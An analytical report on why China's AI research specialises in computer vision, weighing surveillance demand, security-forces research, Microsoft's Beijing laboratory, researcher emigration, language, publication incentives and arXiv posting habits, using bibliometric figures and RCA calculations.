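About 14,000 papers, or 5.5%, named at least one of these tasks. In China the share was 6% in both 2015 and 2019. In 2019 it was 4% in the United States and the European Union, and between 7% and 8% in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. China produced more than a third of the world's surveillance papers, but also more than a third of all vision papers.

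Surveillance papers add almost nothing to China's specialisation in vision. In 2019, vision made up 39% of Chinese AI papers and 30% of the world's, a revealed comparative advantage (RCA) of 1.3. Without the papers on the six surveillance tasks, the shares would be about 37.5% and 28.8%, and the RCA would still be 1.3.

The study does not rule out a broader influence, because general methods also serve surveillance. About half of the vision papers from 2019 named general-purpose tasks, such as detecting objects. A police contractor might pay for that research, or hire the students who did it, even if the papers never mentioned surveillance. In a prominent 2019 paper on person re-identification, Chinese researchers found that general techniques for training neural networks accounted for most of the recent progress on the task.

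This indirect influence would have to be very large to explain the whole specialisation. To bring vision down to 30% of Chinese AI papers, about a third of China's vision papers would have to be removed, and only 6% of China's vision papers are on surveillance tasks. If half are on general-purpose tasks, as in the world as a whole, police demand would also have to be responsible for more than half of those general-purpose papers.

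Demand is a better explanation for China's lead in particular tasks. Chinese researchers wrote 56% of the papers on person re-identification from 2015 to 2019, compared with 40% of all surveillance papers. By 2019 their share of re-identification papers was almost two-thirds. A police force with thousands of cameras has an obvious use for software that follows a person from one camera to the next. Chinese researchers also wrote nearly half of the 2019 papers on crowds and on attempts to fool face recognition. But these are small subjects. Researchers worldwide published fewer than 600 papers on person re-identification in 2019, and 189 on crowds.

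Acharya and colleagues also used a narrow definition. They left out vehicle tracking and general terms such as "video surveillance", although the total would have stayed below 7% with those general terms included. Some of the papers they counted may have nothing to do with the police, since face recognition is also used to unlock phones and sort photographs.

### Broader definitions of surveillance

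A 2025 study in *Nature* by Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues found that vision research is closely tied to surveillance. They analysed more than 19,000 papers presented between 1990 and 2020 at CVPR, the main vision conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. In a random sample, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about people, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, which carries the publisher's press release.

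Most of the difference between 6% and 90% comes from what each study counted. Kalluri and colleagues measured how much vision research could help someone collect information about people, and included research on bodies, everyday activities, and places such as homes, streets and offices. Acharya and colleagues measured how much of it addresses a few tasks closely linked to surveillance. They would leave out a paper on mapping a living room for a robot vacuum cleaner, which could qualify under the broader definition used by Kalluri and colleagues.

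The samples differ too, because CVPR is a selective conference while the 260,000 papers come from all kinds of journals and conferences. Kalluri and colleagues found five times as many papers contributing to surveillance patents in the 2010s as in the 1990s, but some of that increase must reflect CVPR's growth.

The broad definition does little to explain why China specialises in vision, because it includes nearly all vision research and so cannot distinguish China's from other countries'. The United States and China produced the most papers that led to surveillance patents, which is expected because they are the two largest producers of vision research. If 90% of all vision papers qualify, the qualifying share of any country's vision papers can be at most 1.11 times the world average.

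Garcia and Katirai listed 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main vision conferences between 2004 and 2024, and found documented military or surveillance ties for 44% of them. About 30% of those did not disclose the connection publicly. Sponsors recruit and show products at the conferences, so police and military customers could plausibly influence researchers through their suppliers.

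But the 44% is a share of companies, not of research or money, so a conglomerate with one defence contract counts as much as a weapons maker. The figure also covers sponsors from all countries, and no similar figure exists for language or robotics conferences, whose sponsors might have just as many military ties.

### Research by the security forces

China's police and armed forces also do their own research. *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces* (Murdick, Chou and colleagues, 2021) covers papers from 2010 to 2019 with at least one author at the public security ministry, the People's Armed Police or the People's Liberation Army. Military researchers contributed to 94% of the AI papers the study collected from CNKI, the Chinese scholarly database.

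To see what the researchers worked on, Murdick and colleagues grouped papers that tended to cite one another. They then looked at 13,093 papers in the groups most closely related to AI:

| Subject | All security forces | Public security ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 5,503 | 470 |
| Robotics | 546 | 9 |
| Natural language processing | 383 | 47 |
| General and other AI | 6,661 | 285 |

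Vision is by far the largest of the three named fields, making up 42% of the papers overall and 58% of the ministry's. The topics include detecting targets, recognising faces and gaits, matching fingerprints, and analysing images that record many wavelengths of light. The 42% is close to vision's share of all Chinese AI papers in 2019, which Acharya and colleagues put at 39%, although the two studies sorted papers differently.

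These papers can have had very little direct effect on the English-language counts that show China's specialisation, because 93% of the security forces' AI papers appeared only in CNKI. The other 3,734 were mostly in English. If 42% of those were on vision, that would be about 1,600 papers in ten years, less than 2% of the more than 87,000 English-language vision papers that China published from 2015 to 2019 alone.

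The security forces may have more influence by funding universities and giving them problems to work on. Murdick and colleagues counted only papers by the forces' own staff, so their count leaves out university research that the military funded. They report that in 2020 the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles, ran a $1.1 million competition in which university teams worked on image recognition for missile guidance. They also report that in the research group where the Air Force was most active, 56 of its 106 papers had co-authors from universities with close ties to the defence industry.

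The American military is also interested in vision. Garcia and Katirai point to large American defence investments in AI, including Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to detect objects in drone footage. The United States nevertheless has an RCA for vision within AI of only about 0.8. Military demand could explain China's specialisation only if it favoured vision more strongly there than in the United States, or had more influence on what universities publish.

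### Whether state demand has held up

Hikvision's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) suggests that Chinese customers, including the state, have become less important to the company, which is the largest camera maker. It reports that in 2024 Hikvision's overseas and newer businesses together earned more for the first time than its main domestic business, whose three divisions serve the public sector, large enterprises and smaller firms.

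This does not prove that police orders fell. Overseas sales could have overtaken domestic sales while both were growing, and the comparison combines public-sector and private customers. Hikvision says in its *2025 Annual Report* that it relies on its global business to spread the risk of depending on a single market.

South China Morning Post's *China’s computer vision unicorns face challenges on many fronts* describes expanding beyond surveillance as the main challenge for the software firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, which were also trying to sell to shops, banks, hospitals and makers of self-driving cars. Surveillance was evidently still a mainstay of their business, but they could not rely on it for all their growth.

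If vision research depended closely on police orders, a lasting fall in orders should eventually reduce that research. China's specialisation in vision was still as strong in 2024 as in 2019, but the number of papers would fall slowly, because students who chose vision when the police were buying heavily would keep publishing for years after the orders stopped.

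## Researchers, language and publishing habits as explanations

A country can specialise in computer vision without unusual data or a targeted policy. It may have trained more vision researchers than other countries, or its researchers may find vision papers easier to publish than papers in other subjects. Part of the apparent specialisation may also come from how people count papers.

A large supply of engineers does not by itself explain why China specialises in computer vision. Caixin Global's *Tech Firms Race to Enable Machines to See* links China's strength in AI to its emphasis on mathematics education, but people who are good at mathematics can work in any branch of computer science. Because RCA compares subjects within a country, an explanation has to show why trained people went into vision in particular.

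### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

The best candidate is Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which Microsoft (1998) announced in November 1998. The company planned to spend $80 million over six years and increase the staff from five to 100. The planned budget was more than three times what NSFC's programme on vision and hearing spent in about ten years, and the laboratory started ten years before that programme. Its first head was Kai-Fu Lee, who later became the best-known advocate of the data explanation.

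The laboratory, now called Microsoft Research Asia, did research and trained students. It took interns, paid for doctorates at Chinese universities and helped those universities design courses. According to Microsoft Research's *Growing a generation of computer scientists*, the laboratory had published more than 5,000 papers by mid-2018 and had about 7,000 alumni. Its timing fits the rise of vision research better than that of any state programme for vision. Someone who started there as an intern in 2000 could have been running a university group by 2011, when vision was already the largest AI topic among Chinese academics.

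Its most famous result is a 2015 vision paper, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, usually called ResNet. Researchers knew that deeper networks could learn more, but beyond a certain depth, extra layers made the results worse. This was odd, because the extra layers could in principle just copy their input and do no harm. Ordinary training was bad at finding that solution. The ResNet team changed what each block of layers computes from y = F(x) to:

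y = F(x) + x

Here x is the block's input and F is what its layers learn. If changing x wouldn't help, training only has to push F towards zero, and x passes through unchanged. ResNet had 152 layers, compared with 22 for the 2014 winner of the ImageNet contest, according to TWIML's *On AI in China, with Microsoft Research's Peter Lee*. Lee, a Microsoft executive, thought the idea went so strongly against conventional wisdom that a more established Western laboratory might never have pursued it.

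MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019) counted 25,256 citations of "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" by July 2019, more than for any other paper in any field published since 2014. All four authors took their first degrees and doctorates at Chinese universities, including one doctorate in Hong Kong, and none seems to have lived or worked abroad before. For this paper at least, trained people clearly mattered, but private Chinese images did not, since the team won the ImageNet contest with a public American dataset.

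All four later left Microsoft. Xiangyu Zhang and Jian Sun joined Megvii, Shaoqing Ren co-founded Momenta, a Chinese self-driving company, and Kaiming He went to Facebook in California. Other alumni became Alibaba's chief technology officer and Baidu's president. MacroPolo concludes that without the laboratory, Chinese AI would have developed significantly later.

The laboratory's own papers should not have raised China's score in the arXiv study, because Klinger and colleagues excluded papers by researchers at multinational companies. They mention this exclusion only in the 2019 version, but the 2018 version has the same paper counts, so it probably applied there too. Any influence the laboratory had on the result had to come through former interns, funded students and university partners.

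Microsoft's laboratory worked on more than vision, which weakens this explanation. The founding announcement lists speech, vision, graphics, natural language and multimedia, and in 2004 MIT Technology Review praised the laboratory's work on language and speech as well as images. If its alumni spread evenly over those subjects, they should have increased China's research on language too. A count of the 7,000 alumni by subject would do much to settle this, but Microsoft gives only the total. The laboratory also opened too late to explain China's preference for neural networks, which dates from the early 1990s.

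Microsoft has since reduced its presence in China. AsiaOne's *Microsoft retreats in China, but AI boom helps it keep a window open* (2026) reports that the company closed at least 15 branch offices and joint ventures in five years and considered leaving in 2023. It stayed partly to keep access to Chinese engineers. But it has struggled to retain its own engineers, and senior ones have left for Chinese universities and technology firms, according to China Money Network's *Microsoft’s Strategic Dilemma in China Amid AI Innovations* (2026). If a study excludes multinationals, a researcher's move from Microsoft to a Beijing university increases the number of papers counted as Chinese, even if the researcher publishes no more than before.

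### How many trained researchers stayed

Training people raises a country's output only if they work there, and many of China's best AI researchers worked abroad. MacroPolo's *The Talent* found that nearly half of the doctoral students the Beijing laboratory funded at Chinese universities in 2009 and 2010 later worked overseas. MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* reports that about three-quarters of a wider sample of Chinese authors worked outside China.

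The most detailed figures come from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) counts researchers as Chinese if they took their first degree in China. In 2019 these researchers made up 29% of the sampled authors, but only 37% of them worked or studied at Chinese institutions, and 56% at American ones. Chinese institutions had 11% of all authors, which is about 37% of 29%, so nearly all the authors at those institutions must have taken their first degree in China.

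By 2022, Chinese researchers made up nearly half of the authors, and the share working at Chinese institutions had risen to 28%. If almost everyone at those institutions had again studied in China, roughly 60% of Chinese researchers now worked there. The growth came mainly from people who had never left China, since few can have returned from American jobs. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 Chinese researchers in the 2019 sample who were at American institutions, and six years later 87 were still at one and only ten had moved to a Chinese one.

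Emigration could produce a specialisation if researchers in some subjects were more likely to leave than those in others. Suppose China trains 100 vision researchers and 100 language researchers, and 40 of the vision researchers and 70 of the language researchers go abroad. China is left with twice as many vision researchers as language researchers. Jobs at home might have made vision researchers more likely to stay. In 2017 China had 146 computer vision companies, more than in any other part of its AI industry, and they had raised 23% of all the money invested in Chinese AI startups.

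This explanation remains a conjecture because the NeurIPS samples don't separate vision from other subjects. It also isn't fully independent of state demand, because Caixin Global attributes the surge in vision startups mainly to surveillance.

### Images and the English language

Photographs are as useful to researchers in China as to those in the United States, but language research long relied on English texts and tests, and judging whether a model has understood an English text takes good English. A Chinese student might therefore prefer to work on vision. Poor English also makes papers harder to write, but that applies to every field, so it wouldn't favour vision.

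The difficulty was probably not serious, because Chinese researchers submitted many papers to the main language conference, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2019 the United States submitted 820 papers and China 817. In 2020 China led with 1,084, according to ACL 2020's *General Conference Statistics*. Chinese companies did not yet have any well-known language models.

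In 2020 China submitted more papers to the conference than the United States but had fewer accepted. The conference accepted 185 Chinese papers, or 17% of those submitted, and 305 American papers, which must be more than 28% of the smaller American total. The difference in acceptance rates might reflect the disadvantage of working in a second language, or anything else that made Chinese papers less convincing to reviewers.

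China did no worse at ACL than elsewhere. It had 185 papers there, or 0.61 for every American paper, the same ratio as in CSET's count for 13 leading AI conferences in 2019 (China's 31% to America's 51%). At NeurIPS 2020, the ratio was only 0.22, with 259 Chinese papers to 1,178 American ones, according to an analysis reported by Synced (2020). The three counts assign papers to countries in different ways, so small differences between them mean little, but nothing in them suggests that China was unusually weak in language research at the top conferences.

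Chinese companies then developed strong language models. American startups now build on Alibaba's Qwen and on Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. China's share of ACL authors rose steeply in the same period. The table's 2024 and 2025 figures for ACL come from a forum post by Joanne (2025), and its CVPR figures for those years come from Paper Copilot.

| Conference | Subject | What the figures count | China | US | Chinese per American |
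|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2020 | Language | Accepted papers | 185 | 305 | 0.6 |
| ACL 2024 | Language | First authors | 30.5% | 29.5% | 1.0 |
| ACL 2025 | Language | First authors | 51.3% | 14.0% | 3.7 |
| ACL 2025 | Language | All authors | 51.0% | 18.6% | 2.7 |
| CVPR 2024 | Vision | Author entries | 7,145 | 3,271 | 2.2 |
| CVPR 2025 | Vision | Author entries | 8,192 | 2,966 | 2.8 |

In 2025 China's lead over the United States was almost as large at the language conference as at the vision conference. A rise of 21 percentage points in one year is suspiciously fast, and the two years' figures may not measure the same thing. Still, another large language conference, EMNLP, took place in the Chinese city of Suzhou that year, and its general chair described the location as home to a large share of the field's researchers (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2025).

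ETO's much broader counts, which end in 2024, still show a low Chinese share of language research. The gap may have closed only at the top conferences, or only after 2024. The change has more than one possible explanation. Chinese models may have made it easier to do language research in Chinese, and chatbots can correct a researcher's English. But researchers everywhere moved into language models in these years for the interesting results and the jobs, and Chinese researchers may have moved for the same reasons.

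Japan, India and South Korea provide a better test of the language explanation, and only South Korea fits it. Japanese researchers face much the same difficulty with English as Chinese researchers, yet vision makes up a smaller share of AI articles in Japan than worldwide. Indian scientists work mostly in English, yet India leans towards vision. Difficulty with English may have turned some Chinese students away from language research, but it can't be the main reason for the specialisation.

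### Rewards for papers and the cost of entry

Chinese universities have rewarded publication heavily. The China Computer Federation, a professional society, grades conferences and journals as A, B or C, and many departments use its list when they hire and promote. The vision conference CVPR is graded A, but so are ACL and NeurIPS, so the list gives researchers no obvious reason to choose vision.

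Many universities also paid cash bonuses for papers in internationally indexed journals. These could have favoured vision, because papers on medical scans, satellite pictures or factory inspection suit the many engineering journals that such indexes cover, whereas language researchers publish mostly at conferences. But in 2020 the government told universities to stop paying for papers, and China's specialisation in vision was as strong in 2024 as in 2019. Bonuses for journal papers also can't explain China's lead at CVPR, which is a conference.

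The rewards would matter more in a field where a new group could publish quickly, and vision was probably such a field in the 2010s. A student could download ImageNet or COCO, change one part of an existing network and report a better score on the same test everyone else used. MacroPolo attributes part of ResNet's huge citation count to its making one addition to a common method, which others could easily copy. Vision researchers also reuse datasets from other tasks more than language researchers do, which saves them the work of making new ones.

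Public contests helped newcomers become known because judges look at a score rather than a reputation or good English prose. Cortese reports in *From classmates to co-founders, Chinese AI champion Megvii started on campus* that Megvii, founded in late 2011 by computer science graduates from Tsinghua University, won three of the four main categories in the 2017 COCO contest, ahead of Google, Microsoft and Facebook.

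China had many newcomers to AI. MIT Technology Review describes second-tier universities rushing to open AI courses and degrees after the national plan of 2017. This explanation overlaps with policy, since the state encouraged universities to enter AI in general, and the new groups may have chosen vision because of its low costs.

Ease of entry can probably explain many of China's ordinary vision papers, but something else must explain the influential ones. If ease of entry were the main cause, other countries with fast-growing research systems should also lean towards vision, and most of the extra papers should be routine. India fits both predictions, since it leans towards vision among all its AI articles but not among the highly cited ones. China's lean is nearly as strong among highly cited articles as among all articles. Experienced research groups, like those Microsoft's laboratory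 helped to train, are a plausible explanation for the influential papers.

### Posting habits on arXiv

The 2018 study counts only posted papers. If Chinese vision researchers are more likely to post their papers than other Chinese computer scientists, the study overstates China's specialisation, and even a modest difference in posting habits has a large effect on the result.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 computer science papers, 1,000 are Chinese, and vision makes up 20% of the papers from every country, so China's true RCA in vision is 1. Researchers outside China post half of their papers on arXiv, whatever the subject. Chinese vision researchers also post half of theirs, but other Chinese computer scientists post only a quarter. arXiv then holds 100 Chinese vision papers and 200 other Chinese papers, so vision appears to make up 33% of China's output. Vision makes up 21% of all the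 papers on arXiv, so China's measured RCA is 1.6.

Klinger and colleagues' comparison of deep learning with ten other subjects does not remove this problem. If a country's researchers posted only their vision papers on arXiv, the country would appear to specialise in vision whether or not it did. The only posting rate they report is for NeurIPS in 2017, when more than 55% of the papers were on arXiv, and they do not break it down by country.

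Vision researchers have reason to post papers early. In a contest-driven field, a group that waits a year for a journal may find that another group has beaten its score. The ResNet team posted its paper online immediately after winning a contest. But researchers in every country have this incentive. Early posting would distort the RCA only if the gap in posting between vision and other subjects were wider in China than elsewhere, and nobody seems to have measured that.

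Data from outside arXiv largely confirm that the specialisation exists. China's strength in vision appears in CVPR's lists of accepted papers, in patents and in Elsevier's publication database, none of which depend on researchers posting to arXiv. CSET's counts are slightly less independent of arXiv than they look, because its database includes arXiv preprints along with journal and conference papers.

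These sources are less useful for judging the size of the specialisation, because most of them compare vision with the rest of AI, while the 2018 study compared it with all of computer science. If Chinese researchers in databases, networks or programming languages rarely use arXiv, the study's figure is too high, and comparisons within AI would not reveal the error. A researcher could easily check this by taking a random sample of Chinese and foreign papers from a peer-reviewed database and counting how many in each subject are also on arXiv.

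### Hong Kong and Singapore

Hong Kong and Singapore are useful comparisons because they resemble mainland China in some ways but lack its population and its AI plans. In Klinger and colleagues' chart of deep learning specialisation, they come directly after China, followed by Switzerland, Canada, Australia and South Korea. The chart must be ordered by RCA, because the United States, the largest producer, is eighth, and France, which the paper describes as having low specialisation, is sixteenth.

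Hong Kong has about 0.5% of the mainland's population, and Singapore slightly less. Neither can have a large domestic stock of images, and the mainland's ministries did not write plans for either. If both places are nearly as specialised as China, a huge population and a Chinese-style AI plan are not necessary for a high score. Their universities also teach in English, which further weakens the language explanation.

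Researchers shared with Hong Kong are one possible reason. Kaiming He, ResNet's lead author, earned his doctorate at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Tang Xiao'ou, whose group at the same university became SenseTime, had worked at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, according to the online history *microsoft research*. Harry Shum, one of the laboratory's founders, now works with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, according to The Washington Times (2025). People who had studied or worked together could have brought the same interest in computer vision to both mainland China and Hong Kong.

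The evidence for Singapore is weaker. Microsoft Research Asia's *About us* lists staff in both Singapore and Hong Kong today, but that is little evidence about the years before 2018. The timing also differs, because Singapore's specialisation grew rapidly after 2012 while China's hardly changed. Singapore may instead have moved into deep learning once the field became successful, as South Korea did.

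Joint papers could also raise the two scores. A paper with authors in Shenzhen and Hong Kong counts for both places, so Hong Kong would look more like the mainland even if its other research had no special focus. But if 30% of Hong Kong's papers were written jointly with mainland researchers and had the mainland's RCA of 1.7, and the rest had an RCA of 1, Hong Kong's overall RCA would be only about 1.2.

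Size may also explain Hong Kong's high score. Two or three large groups can give an extreme score to a small research system with a few strong engineering universities. Hong Kong is missing from the study's chart of the 20 countries with the most papers, so its RCA is probably based on a small number of papers. Switzerland and Canada come next in the ranking without any comparable tie to Chinese universities, so a high score does not require one.

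Hong Kong's strength in deep learning has lasted. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports an analysis of more than 5,000 papers at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading deep learning conference. Among the 50 institutions that contributed most, mainland China accounted for about 44% of the total and Hong Kong for 7.7%. Hong Kong's share was about a sixth of the mainland's, though it has only a tiny fraction of the mainland's population. Counting only the top 50 favours places whose researchers work in a few big universities, but that can't explain a difference this large.

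The comparison has two limits as a test of the data and policy explanations. The chart covers deep learning, and the study gives no vision scores for either place. Hong Kong is also not completely cut off from the mainland's data and money, since SenseTime sold software to mainland police. Singapore had no such market next door, so a high vision score there would be stronger evidence than one in Hong Kong. Anyone could calculate Singapore's score from the study's public data.
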